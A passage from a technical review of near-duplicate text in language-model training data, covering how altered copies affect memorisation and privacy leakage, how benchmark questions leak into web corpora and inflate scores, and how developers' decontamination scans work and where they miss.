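| 20 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With 5-grams, token coverage stays within 0.17 of ρ throughout. Jaccard similarity falls much faster, so a threshold of 0.8 misses a passage with only five changed tokens, even though that passage still has more than three quarters of an exact copy's effect. Coverage with 13-grams is a poor guide to ρ once changes are frequent, and is 0 if they are evenly spaced, as in the earlier example with every tenth token replaced. Shilov and colleagues had the same problem with 13-gram Jaccard similarity, which was close to 0 for copies with very different values of ρ.

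Token coverage matches ρ less closely for other alterations. Shuffled 10-grams have a 5-gram token coverage of 1.0, but their ρ was 0.44 when half the pairs were reversed. Token coverage also misses some copies that contribute to memorisation. When the researchers deleted 20 evenly spaced tokens from the sequence, leaving no shared run longer than four tokens, 5-gram coverage was 0 but ρ was 0.38.

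A bigger problem is that most developers apply the threshold to whole documents, which keeps every long page that carries a version of the same short notice. Removing whole documents still helps, and it cut copying tenfold on C4, but it leaves in much of the repeated text that causes memorisation.

Measuring coverage over short passages would find more of these copies. With 5-grams and a threshold of 0.5, a search of 100-token passages would flag most copies with up to 20 scattered replacements. It would also flag quotations, common phrases and standard code, and removing those would leave gaps in otherwise good documents. Olmo 3's passage search would miss a copy with an edit every 50 tokens, because it contains no repeated 500-byte string.

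### How far the result carries

The study used small models that had already finished pretraining, and the researchers trained them further on text that included the sequences. The chosen sequences and their copies made up about 1% of this extra text, a far larger share than any single passage would have in a real corpus. The value of ρ changed little with the learning rate. It was similar for GPT-Neo models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and slightly higher for one of 125 million. These results do not establish that the figures hold for a model a hundred times larger trained from scratch, which Shilov and colleagues say might rely more on meaning.

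The use of artificial text seems to matter less, since the result was nearly the same when the sequences were close to gibberish. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 50 sequences from SlimPajama and their real near-duplicates. In that test, ρ was 0.71 for copies within 10 edits, 0.67 for those 21 to 30 edits away and 0.32 for those 41 to 50 away. The 0.67 is well above the 0.40 for artificial copies with 25 replacements. Real edits often occur close together, as in the changed fields of a template, which leaves longer runs of text intact and may explain the gap.

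A more serious limit is that the test detects traces of a sequence, whether or not the model can reproduce it. After ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B could complete only 4 of the 100 sequences exactly when given the first half, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version only 5. The researchers also scored how closely each continuation resembled the true one, using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1:

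| Copies in the training data | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| One exact | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| One exact, nine with 50 tokens replaced | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| One exact, nine with 10 tokens replaced | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| Ten exact | 0.175 | 0.308 |

Lightly altered copies clearly made the models reproduce more of the text. Copies with half their tokens replaced made no difference to how much the smaller model reproduced and little difference for the larger one, although they raised the score on the detection test. The risk of verbatim copying therefore comes mainly from close copies.

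*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), Imperial College London's announcement of the study, goes further than this evidence. It gives the example of colleagues who each ask a chatbot for help with different documents from one confidential project. The researchers did not test such a case, and their results on paraphrases suggest that the effect would be weak unless the requests shared much of their wording.

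*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with evidence from real news articles. The researchers fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia 2.8B on different selections of articles. They set a test for detecting training articles to give 1% false alarms when the training data contained neither the article nor a near-duplicate of it. When the data contained a near-duplicate but not the article itself, the test wrongly reported the article as training data in 99.7% of cases.

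They then removed near-duplicates at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 and trained again, this time setting the test's false-alarm rate at 5%. The test gave a wrong report in about 99% of cases when the surviving near-duplicates had a similarity of 0.7 to 0.8, and in about 92% when the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7. For paraphrases that shared almost no 5-grams with the article, the rate was 10%. Wording again mattered more than meaning, although paraphrases had a larger effect in a separate experiment with several passes over the data. Training on the exact article also had its own effect, which the test could partly distinguish when near-duplicates were present.

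Borkar and colleagues found a correlation between repeated 8-grams and memorisation in fine-tuning. This supports the idea that surviving near-duplicates cause memorisation, but it does not prove that removing the repeated wording would have prevented it.

### Removing text that overlaps with e-mail addresses

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested that step directly with e-mail addresses in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*. They inserted addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on the result. After each tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts of unrelated web text and searched its output for the addresses.

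The model did not output some addresses soon after training on them, but did later, after training on other text. The researchers found 177 such cases. For each, they took the batch of training data that came just before the model output the address, removed any text containing the names in the address, and repeated that stage of training. The model then output only 10 of the 177 addresses.

Some of the 177 addresses would have stopped being extractable after any change to the data. In a related test with four addresses, the researchers replaced the intervening data with a new random selection seven times for each address, and the address became extractable in 35.7% of trials. At that rate, about 63 of the 177 would have been extractable after a random replacement, compared with the 10 that were. Four addresses give only a rough baseline, but the gap is large enough to suggest that overlapping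 names cause much of the effect. The shared text was often just a name, which is too short for any of the deduplication methods described so far to flag.

When the researchers removed the addresses that a model had revealed and fine-tuned again, the new model revealed others. It took four rounds of removal before the same prompts produced no new addresses. The original model could already predict the newly revealed addresses easily, so they had probably been close to appearing in its output.

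### Completing text that the model never trained on

A model that can learn a passage from altered copies may complete text that is absent from its training data under the usual definitions. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) defines a text as a member of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram of a chosen length with that data, so any text with token coverage above 0 is a member.

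Researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and found 151,598 document openings, each 50 tokens long, whose second half the model could complete exactly from the first. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch, but the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. The researchers examined a random selection of those and found near-duplicates of every one in the original training data.

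Stricter filtering nearly eliminated the problem. When the researchers deleted every 50-token stretch that shared even one 5-gram with a sequence, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the sequences. Most of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A filter this strict is useful as an experiment, but it would delete a lot of unrelated text from a real corpus.

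Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the test while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having trained on them verbatim. This share depends on which sequences the researchers select, so it does not apply to text in general.

Because of such cases, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a sequence as training data if it lies within a chosen distance of any training sequence of the same length. An article therefore counts as training data even if the model trained only on a slightly edited version of it. A researcher who treats such an article as new text will mistake memorisation for generalisation.

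Altered copies can also defeat protections that developers add during training. Goldfish loss, used to train Apertus, hashes the 50 tokens before each token to decide whether to exclude it from the loss. *Apertus* acknowledges that even a small difference between two copies changes the hash, so one altered word can change which of the next 50 tokens are excluded.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed a similar weakness by fine-tuning models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of a short text, with different tokens replaced in each. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original exactly after training on versions in which half the tokens were random. Copies are unlikely to be nearly this concentrated in natural data, but the result explains why goldfish loss works best after developers have removed near-duplicates from the corpus.

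## How overlap between training and test data distorts benchmark scores

Test material can reach a model's training data through copies of validation text and through web pages that quote or republish public benchmark questions. Researchers have directly measured the effect of the validation copies. They have also found many benchmark questions in web corpora, but few experiments have tested how much those questions raise scores.

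### Validation text with copies in the training set

Lee and colleagues searched for overlap between the training and validation sets of their four corpora, using both of their deduplication methods:

| Corpus | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training | Validation tokens inside a 50-token string that also occurs in training |
|---|---|---|
| RealNews | 14.35% | 3.37% |
| LM1B | 4.92% | 0.019% |
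| C4 | 4.60% | 1.38% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.72% | 0.67% |

The RealNews and LM1B rates are close to the shares of training examples that had near-duplicates in the training set itself, 13.63% and 4.86%. A random split would produce this similarity because it spreads copies across both sides of the split. In C4, about 5.7 million training pages had a near-duplicate among the validation pages, so much of the duplicated validation text appeared many times in training.

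To find out what the copies did to test results, Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of models that other teams had released. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better.

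| Model | Validation set | All examples | Examples with copies in training | Unique examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | LM1B | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Transformer-XL, a 2019 language model, gave tokens in the duplicated examples a typical probability of about 10%, compared with 4% in the unique ones. The effect on the official score is much smaller because most examples have no copies. Transformer-XL's perplexity is 8% lower on the whole set than on unique text. For the two sizes of GROVER, a news-writing model, the difference is 2% and 3%.

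Small differences like these can still lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14.35% of a validation set has copies in training. Model A has a perplexity of 20 on unique text and 15 on the copied text. Model B is worse on unique text, at 20.5, but has memorised more and reaches 10 on the copies. Over the whole set, A's perplexity is 19.2 and B's is 18.5, so the developer picks B even though A is better at predicting new text.

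The gap between duplicated and unique examples does not prove memorisation alone, because much duplicated web text comes from templates that any model would find easy to predict. Lee and colleagues controlled for this by testing their own C4 models on the same validation examples. Models trained on the original corpus and on its two deduplicated versions had similar perplexity on unique examples. On examples with copies in the original training set, the models trained on deduplicated text had significantly higher perplexity. Every model was tested on the same examples, so how easy they were to predict cannot explain the difference.

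The researchers trained three 110-million-parameter models on each version of C4 to measure chance variation. The pattern also held at 1.5 billion parameters. But the smaller models all scored about the same on the whole C4 validation set, so the copied 4.60% had little effect on the overall result.

### Benchmark questions in web corpora

A developer can remove copies from a validation set before training. Public benchmarks are harder to protect, because anyone may post their questions online. *Infini-gram mini* reports a search for 24 benchmarks in the Pile, in DCLM-baseline and in recent Common Crawl releases. For each test question the program takes the 50-character string that starts at each word and calculates

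η = (strings that occur at least once in the corpus) / (all strings taken from the question)

This is a form of n-gram coverage by the whole corpus, with characters as the units. A question is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. The cut-offs come from Meta's report on its Llama 2 models. For benchmarks that ask about a passage, the program checks the passage instead of the question.

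The upper cut-off is strict for short questions. A 40-word question with five-letter words has 32 such strings, and changing one word in the middle breaks nine of them. Coverage drops to 0.72, so a copy with one changed word counts only as suspicious.

The table gives the share of dirty test items, from samples of up to 1,000 per benchmark:

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 | Common Crawl, February 2025 |
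|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 8.0% | 18.4% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 5.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
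| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The older benchmarks overlap most. Benchmarks that are newer than a corpus are absent from it and appear in later crawls, though the 10% for AIME 2024 is only three questions out of 30. The rates also vary widely between crawls a month apart. SQuAD went from 2.7% to 33.0%, probably because the second crawl happened to fetch pages that contain much of it.

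Four benchmarks had no dirty questions in any of the four corpora: Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, WinoGrande and HellaSwag. The cut-off matters a lot for HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. In DCLM-baseline, 34.1% of its questions were suspicious, although none were dirty.

A leaked question is most useful to a model if the answer comes with it. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, read the text around one matching string from each dirty item and sort the items:

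| What the corpus contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |

Some of the remaining items were coincidental matches. The share without answers may be too high, because GPT-4o mini read only 400 characters on either side of the string and would have missed an answer key at the foot of a page.

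Benchmark questions appear on the web in several places. The AIME questions come from a website that publishes the contest's problems. One GPQA question comes from a blog post that quotes it as an example. Most of the GSM8K matches come from another dataset, which presents the same problems with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can find the mistake. Training on that dataset would expose a model to GSM8K's questions with wrong answers.

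### Why a match need not raise the score

The search shows that a corpus contains benchmark text, but it does not measure any model's score. A model may never train on the matching page. DCLM-baseline holds about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a model that trains on a random 70 billion of them has only about a 2% chance of training on a question that appears in the corpus once.

The match may also be in text that the model receives during the test anyway. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so any corpus that includes Wikipedia or copies of it will match them. The model receives the passage along with the question, so having trained on the passage helps it much less than having trained on the question and answer. SQuAD's 40.1%, the highest rate in DCLM-baseline, is therefore weaker evidence of inflated scores than MMLU's 27.7%.

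Even when a model trains on a question with its answer, the score rises only if it would otherwise have got that question wrong. Let a be the accuracy of a model that has not trained on any leaked questions, c the share of questions that leaked with their answers, and m the share of leaked questions it would have missed but now answers correctly. If leaked questions are as hard as the rest, the score rises by

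c × m × (1 − a)

About 85% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline came with answers. If that holds for MMLU, c, the share of questions leaked with their answers, is about 0.23. A model with a true accuracy of 70% could gain at most 7 points from the leak, and a model at 90% at most 2.3. If the model memorises only a tenth of the leaked questions, the gains shrink to 0.7 and 0.23 points.

Researchers cannot find m just by comparing scores on leaked and unleaked questions, because the leaked ones may be easier. Questions that many websites repeat tend to concern well-known facts, which a model can learn from thousands of other pages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, and that a model answers 85% of those and 70% of the others correctly. If the same model trained without the leaked pages would have scored 82% on those 300 questions, the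 leak accounts for only three points of the 15-point gap and adds 0.9 points to the score on the whole benchmark.

Comparing older and newer benchmarks has the same weakness. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that models do better on datasets released before their training data cutoff than on later ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would newer benchmarks being harder.

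### Inserting test questions at random

Wei and colleagues avoided this confusion by contaminating a corpus themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline. For each combination they trained a standard model and another whose training text also contained test questions, book passages and biographies. They randomly assigned each item to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. Because the assignment was random, the items inserted 0 times were on average as hard as the others and served as the control group. They also discarded test questions that already occurred verbatim in the corpus. The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

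In the 100-billion-token corpus, a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and PopQA (short factual questions), and more copies generally raised it further. The same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token corpus, and the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller models.

Memorisation also depended on when the items were inserted. When the researchers inserted them only during the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter model no longer had them memorised by the end. Inserting them during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies over the whole run.

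These results are hard to extrapolate to the largest current models. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, almost 50 times the size of the larger Hubble corpus, which would weaken the effect of a single copy. But such models also have many more parameters, which would strengthen it. The experiment does not show which effect is larger.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether training on some of a benchmark's questions helped with the rest. On questions the researchers had never inserted, the contaminated models did no better than the standard ones, apart from small gains on PopQA and under some ways of scoring HellaSwag.

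Near-duplicates of test questions in the training data can lower a benchmark score as well as raise it. Each WinoGrande question asks which of two words fills a gap, and each has a twin with almost the same wording and the opposite answer. For example, one sentence might say that a trophy did not fit in a suitcase because the ___ was too large, and its twin would end "too small". The researchers inserted only one question from each pair into the training data. The contaminated models did worse on the twins of inserted questions than on questions with no inserted twin, presumably because they had learned to associate the answer with the wording.

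The gains also depended on the question's format. When the inserted text presented a WinoGrande question as multiple choice but the test asked the model to fill in the blank, accuracy could fall as the number of copies rose.

In another run, the researchers inserted paraphrases of MMLU questions instead of the originals, and the models then did no better than guessing on the originals. This is weak evidence that paraphrases are harmless, because the standard models trained on the same amount of text scored only 24.9% and 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so they had little ability for the paraphrases to build on. Paraphrased biographies did teach the models personal details that they could repeat when asked in other words.

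Near-duplicates spoiled the control group for ELLie, one of the inserted benchmarks, which tests whether a model understands sentences that leave words out. Many of its items share the same first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, but the researchers did not detect them when they checked for duplicates. Random assignment put some of these items in the inserted groups and their near-duplicates in the control group. The contaminated models answered more than half of the control items correctly, while the standard models scored close to zero. When a benchmark's items are this similar, leaking some of them can inflate the score on nearly all of them.

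Contamination could hardly raise scores on MUNCH, a test of metaphors, because the standard models already answered more than 96% of its items correctly.

### Retraining without the matching pages

Inserting test questions into training data shows how contamination can affect benchmark scores. To measure its effect at the levels found in real corpora, researchers can remove the pages that match test questions and retrain the model.

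In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) searched for benchmark text in a sample of about 155 million English web pages, which they had translated to make training data for other languages. They looked for runs of 8 to 13 tokens from 32 benchmarks, ignoring runs that occurred ten or more times in the corpus, and flagged 34,969 pages, about 0.02% of the total. They then trained two 0.6-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the flagged pages and one without. The models' average scores on five benchmarks rose similarly throughout training, and neither model had a consistent advantage.

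There was little overlap to remove between the training data and the five benchmarks used to score the model. Two thirds of the flagged pages (23,275) matched BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, which was not one of the five. Of the five, HellaSwag matched 3,034 pages, ARC-Easy 157, ARC-Challenge 109, PIQA 2 and OpenBookQA 1. The model was also smaller than any of Wei and colleagues' models, and smaller models need more copies of a question to memorise it. The result rules out a large effect for this corpus and model size, but a larger model might have gained more from the same pages.

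Idahl and colleagues left the flagged pages in the translated corpus they released because they judged the risk to be low. They acknowledge earlier work showing that translated benchmark questions can raise scores even when a search for shared text doesn't find them.

A more demanding test came from Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, who deliberately chose training pages that resembled the benchmarks. They compared word frequencies using unigram cross-entropy. If Q(w) is the share of a benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share in the training text, then

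UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

where the sum runs over every word in the benchmark. The value is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the training text. The measure ignores word order, so a page can have a good score without sharing a single phrase with the benchmark.

Kim and colleagues kept the 20% of DCLM's pages that best matched the vocabulary of seven benchmarks, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from those pages. Its average score on the seven was 4.13 points higher than that of a model trained on randomly chosen pages. Because this selection could easily pick up pages that contain the benchmarks themselves, the researchers removed the pages flagged by a search for 13-word sequences shared with the benchmarks, repeated the selection and trained a new model. The gain was still 3.40 points.

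Contamination that this search detects therefore explains at most 0.73 points of the gain, less than a fifth. The true share is probably smaller. Scores of models trained on the selected text with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, so part of the drop may be chance. When the researchers kept the training data unchanged and removed the matching questions from the tests instead, the gain changed by at most 0.05 points. Neither check covers questions whose copies in the corpus were edited every dozen words, because a search for 13-word runs would miss them.

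### Similar vocabulary without copied questions

The remaining 3.40 points suggest another way training data can favour a benchmark. The selected pages raised scores on the seven chosen benchmarks, while the average on four others moved up and down without a trend as the selection became stricter. A developer could therefore improve a published score by training on text that sounds like the benchmark, even if the corpus contains none of its questions. Some of that gain may be real learning, since pages that use the vocabulary of school science often teach the subject, but the gain would be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

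When a model trained on one corpus outscores a model trained on another, it is risky to blame contamination, because the difference may come from how closely each corpus's vocabulary matches the benchmark's. Kim and colleagues compared models trained on C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText, an older collection of web pages. On all ten benchmarks they tested, the corpus with the closer vocabulary generally gave the higher score. This held even for SWAG, SocialIQA and LAMBADA, where at most 0.01% of items shared a 13-word run with the study's samples of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. So few matches are unlikely to explain the differences in score.

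Contamination may also have affected scores on two other benchmarks, MMLU and the science question set SciQ. FineWeb-Edu had the most matching items for both, at 4.91% for SciQ and 1.39% for MMLU, and training on it produced the highest scores on both. But FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages, which would help a model with these subjects even if every matching page were removed.

Match rates depend heavily on how much text the researchers search. Kim and colleagues found that 0.08% of ARC-Challenge items shared a 13-word run with DCLM, while *Infini-gram mini* reports that 32.6% of test questions were contaminated. The two searches used different rules, but the gap probably arises mainly because Kim and colleagues searched a sample of at most one million pages, well under a thousandth of the corpus. A low rate in a small sample is weak evidence of how many questions are in the full corpus,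 though it is a better guide to how many a model trained on a similarly small part will have seen.

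## Removing benchmark text from training data

Deduplication does little to remove leaked test questions. It compares documents with one another, so a question that appears on only one page matches nothing and stays. If twenty websites have copied the question, the program deletes nineteen copies and keeps one, and a single copy was enough to raise some scores in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Most leaked questions also appear inside longer pages. A 60-token question quoted in a 2,000-token blog post makes up 3% of the post, far below any threshold for deleting a document.

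Developers therefore run a separate search, called decontamination, that compares each training document with the benchmarks. They want to publish reliable scores, and they also use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model during training. So contamination can lead to a worse final model, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models.

This search needs much less memory than deduplication because benchmarks are small. A collection of 100,000 questions of 60 tokens each has 4.8 million 13-grams. At 16 bytes for each hash and its question number, the index takes about 77 megabytes. Each machine can hold a full copy of the index and scan its own part of the corpus independently.

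### Building the index and scanning the corpus

Developers differ in the details, but the full procedure looks like this:

1. List the benchmarks, and split each test item into its question, its answer and any passage it asks about.
2. Normalise the text, cut it into n-grams, and store a hash of each n-gram with the number of its item.
3. Delete n-grams that also occur in the benchmark's public training questions, or in stock instructions such as "read the following passage and choose the answer that best completes the sentence".
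4. Read the corpus, normalise it in the same way, and look up every n-gram in the index.
5. For each document that matches an item, calculate how much of the item the document contains.
6. Remove the documents that pass the threshold, and record which item each one matched and with what score.

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, describe the first half of this procedure for an open corpus of 211 billion tokens. They lowercased the benchmark text and deleted common English words such as "the" and "of" before cutting it into 13-grams. Each 13-gram then covers a longer stretch of the original sentence, and a copy still matches if only these common words have changed. But this leaves short questions out of the index. A 20-word question with eight common words has only twelve words left, too few for a 13-gram.

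The third step keeps the scan from flagging legitimate training text. Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of practice questions that developers may use freely, and MixtureVitae includes the one for GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. Without this step, the scan would flag a practice question as a leak if it shared a long phrase with a test question. But if a test question is nearly identical to a practice question, the step removes most of its n-grams from the index, and the scan can no longer find leaked copies of it.

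For the last step, *K2-Horizon* recorded the file and line of every match, so it had to rewrite only the files with matches. It logged each line it removed. It deleted the whole document rather than just the matched text, which also removes any answer or worked solution printed beside the question.

### From one shared run to a share of the question

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it searched for runs of 13 words (13-grams) that occurred in both the training data and the tests, and counted any shared run as a match. Developers still often use 13-grams. Kim and colleagues followed this protocol to remove benchmark text from DCLM before retraining, dropping every document that shared at least one 13-gram with their index of benchmark text. This removed about 820,000 of 630 million documents, or 0.13%.

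A single shared run of words is weak evidence of contamination when the test item is long. Thirteen words in a row may come from a proverb, a legal phrase or a Wikipedia sentence that the benchmark and the web page both quote. Developers have therefore checked each match more closely or required a larger overlap.

*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for training medical models, takes the first approach. Its developers flagged every training sample that shared any 8-gram with a benchmark prompt, then aligned the two texts token by token to discard coincidental matches, a method they adapted from Apertus. They report that this still catches lightly reworded questions.

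Reflection requires a larger overlap. It removes a training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-grams of any test or validation item, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection chose the 30% threshold and the 13-gram length after experiments on precision and recall.

The K2-Horizon developers used decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, and set it to search for matching 8-grams instead of the default 5-grams. The tool extends each match token by token, then scores the question, the answer and any passage, so copying the question alone gives a lower score than copying all three. A rare n-gram adds more to the score than a common one, and a short item needs a closer match to count. The developers removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher.

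### A 60-token question

A question of 60 tokens has 60 − 13 + 1 = 48 13-grams, if none repeats. Beam's rule removes a document that contains at least 30% of them, which is 14.4, so the document needs at least 15. An unbroken run of L copied tokens contains L − 12 13-grams, so the rule removes a page that quotes 27 consecutive tokens, slightly less than half of the question.

Small changes spread through the text can defeat the rule. The table shows several kinds of copy, with the share of the question's 13-grams and 8-grams that survive in each:

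| Copy of the 60-token question | 13-grams surviving | Beam's rule | 8-grams surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 48 of 48 (1.00) | Removes | 53 of 53 (1.00) |
| One run of 27 tokens | 15 of 48 (0.31) | Removes | 20 of 53 (0.38) |
| One token changed in the middle | 35 of 48 (0.73) | Removes | 45 of 53 (0.85) |
| Three tokens changed, evenly spaced | 9 of 48 (0.19) | Keeps | 29 of 53 (0.55) |
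| Every thirteenth token changed | 0 of 48 (0) | Keeps | 21 of 53 (0.40) |

A copy with three changed tokens gets past Beam's rule, even though the other 57 are the same. The overlap is clearer in the 8-grams, but K2-Horizon's threshold of 0.85 is also much higher. By a plain count, even a copy with one changed token would be borderline. K2-Horizon's actual scores will differ somewhat from these shares because the tool gives rare n-grams more weight.

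The length of a question also affects how much of it must be copied to meet Beam's rule. A 200-token question has 188 13-grams, and the rule requires 57 of them to match. A copied run of 69 tokens, about a third of the question, is enough. A 20-token question has 8 13-grams, of which 3 must match, so the run must be 15 tokens long, or three quarters of the question. A 13-token question has only one 13-gram, so it must be copied in full.

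A 12-token question has no 13-grams, so the 13-gram rule cannot catch it. Adding the answer options to the indexed text helps only if web pages copy the options too. With 20 tokens of options, the item has twenty 13-grams, but a page that contains only the question still matches none of them. Shorter n-grams can catch such questions, since 12 tokens contain five 8-grams, but they also match more unrelated text, because short questions are often ordinary sentences.

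### How much the scans found

| Corpus | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM, Kim and colleagues | One shared 13-word run | Removed 0.13% of 630 million documents |
| MixtureVitae, Nguyen and colleagues | Three shared 13-grams that make up at least 0.1% of the document's 13-grams | Flagged 0.142% of 346 million documents |
| FLUX, Gowtham and colleagues | Exact or near-exact match, using decon | Removed 243 of about 62 million documents (0.0004%) |
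| *K2-Horizon* | Weighted 8-gram score of 0.85 | Removed 88,625 documents; contamination was at most 0.026% in any dataset |
| Beam | 30% of an item's 13-grams | No count given with the rule |
| NVIDIA, data for later training | Overlap, embeddings and a language-model judge | Matched a quarter of MATH-500 and about 15% of two other benchmarks |

The share of documents that Kim and colleagues removed was more than 300 times the share that Gowtham and colleagues removed, although both corpora consist of filtered pages from Common Crawl. The benchmarks they searched for were not identical, but most of the difference probably comes from their rules for removing documents, because a single shared run of 13 words is far more common than a near-exact copy of a question.

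The share of documents removed can also understate contamination. The 243 documents in FLUX, out of 62 million, contained 517 different test items. Of these, 322 came from MMLU, the set of exam questions, which is roughly 2% of its approximately 14,000 test questions. Many pages contain several questions because people post whole lists of them. In K2-Horizon's data, 32 documents produced 565 matches with one benchmark on causal judgement.

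The K2-Horizon developers found 197,149 matches in the 88,625 documents they removed. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of them, while AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions, had none. About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were near-exact copies. Reworded copies may be rare, or a scan for 8-grams may usually miss them.

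Synthetic conversations had the highest contamination rate, followed by synthetic text that a model had written from retrieved documents. Web pages were contaminated too. A developer who scans only the web text and then has a model generate training material can put benchmark text back into the training data.

### Adding embeddings and a judge

NVIDIA used a more elaborate search to check the data for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, against 30 benchmarks. The search measures what share of a benchmark question's 8-word and 13-word runs occur in a training sample. It also cuts both texts into overlapping 512-byte pieces, converts each piece into an embedding, and takes the highest similarity between a piece of one text and a piece of the other.

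For each benchmark question, the program selects the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each measure. If a selected sample has a wording overlap of at least 0.5 or an embedding similarity of at least 0.75, the program sends it to a judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The judge decides how the sample relates to the question and rates the unfair advantage it would give from 0 to 4. Four relations count as contamination:

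- The sample copies the question.
- The sample restates the same problem in other words.
- Solving the sample's problem produces the benchmark's answer.
- The same method solves both problems, which differ only in numbers or surface details.

A shared topic or format does not count. NVIDIA removed samples with one of the four relations and a rating of at least 3.

No one knows which samples in a real corpus are contaminated, so NVIDIA tested the method on altered benchmark questions. It altered every question from GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, in 13 ways, most of them at four strengths. It then mixed the altered questions with unaltered ones from similar benchmarks. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, wording overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered versions, embeddings 61.2%, and the judge 87.5%. Over both tests, the judge wrongly flagged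 one of 12,763 unrelated questions.

The table shows the share found by at least one of the three methods, for seven of the alterations:

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Neighbouring words reordered | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Problem made more general | 73.6% | 65.0% |
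| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Some of the misses were harmless, because the most heavily altered questions no longer identified the original. But the search on real data may have missed more copies than these figures suggest, because the judge saw only the samples selected by the two measures that need less compute. If a popular question has dozens of copies, some may not be selected and would stay in the training data. Deduplicating first would reduce this problem.

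The method would also take a lot of compute to run on a whole pretraining corpus. The number of judgements depends mainly on the number of benchmark questions, but the program has to compute embeddings for all the training text. A trillion tokens of English, at about four characters each, would need roughly 16 billion embeddings.

### Copies that the scans miss

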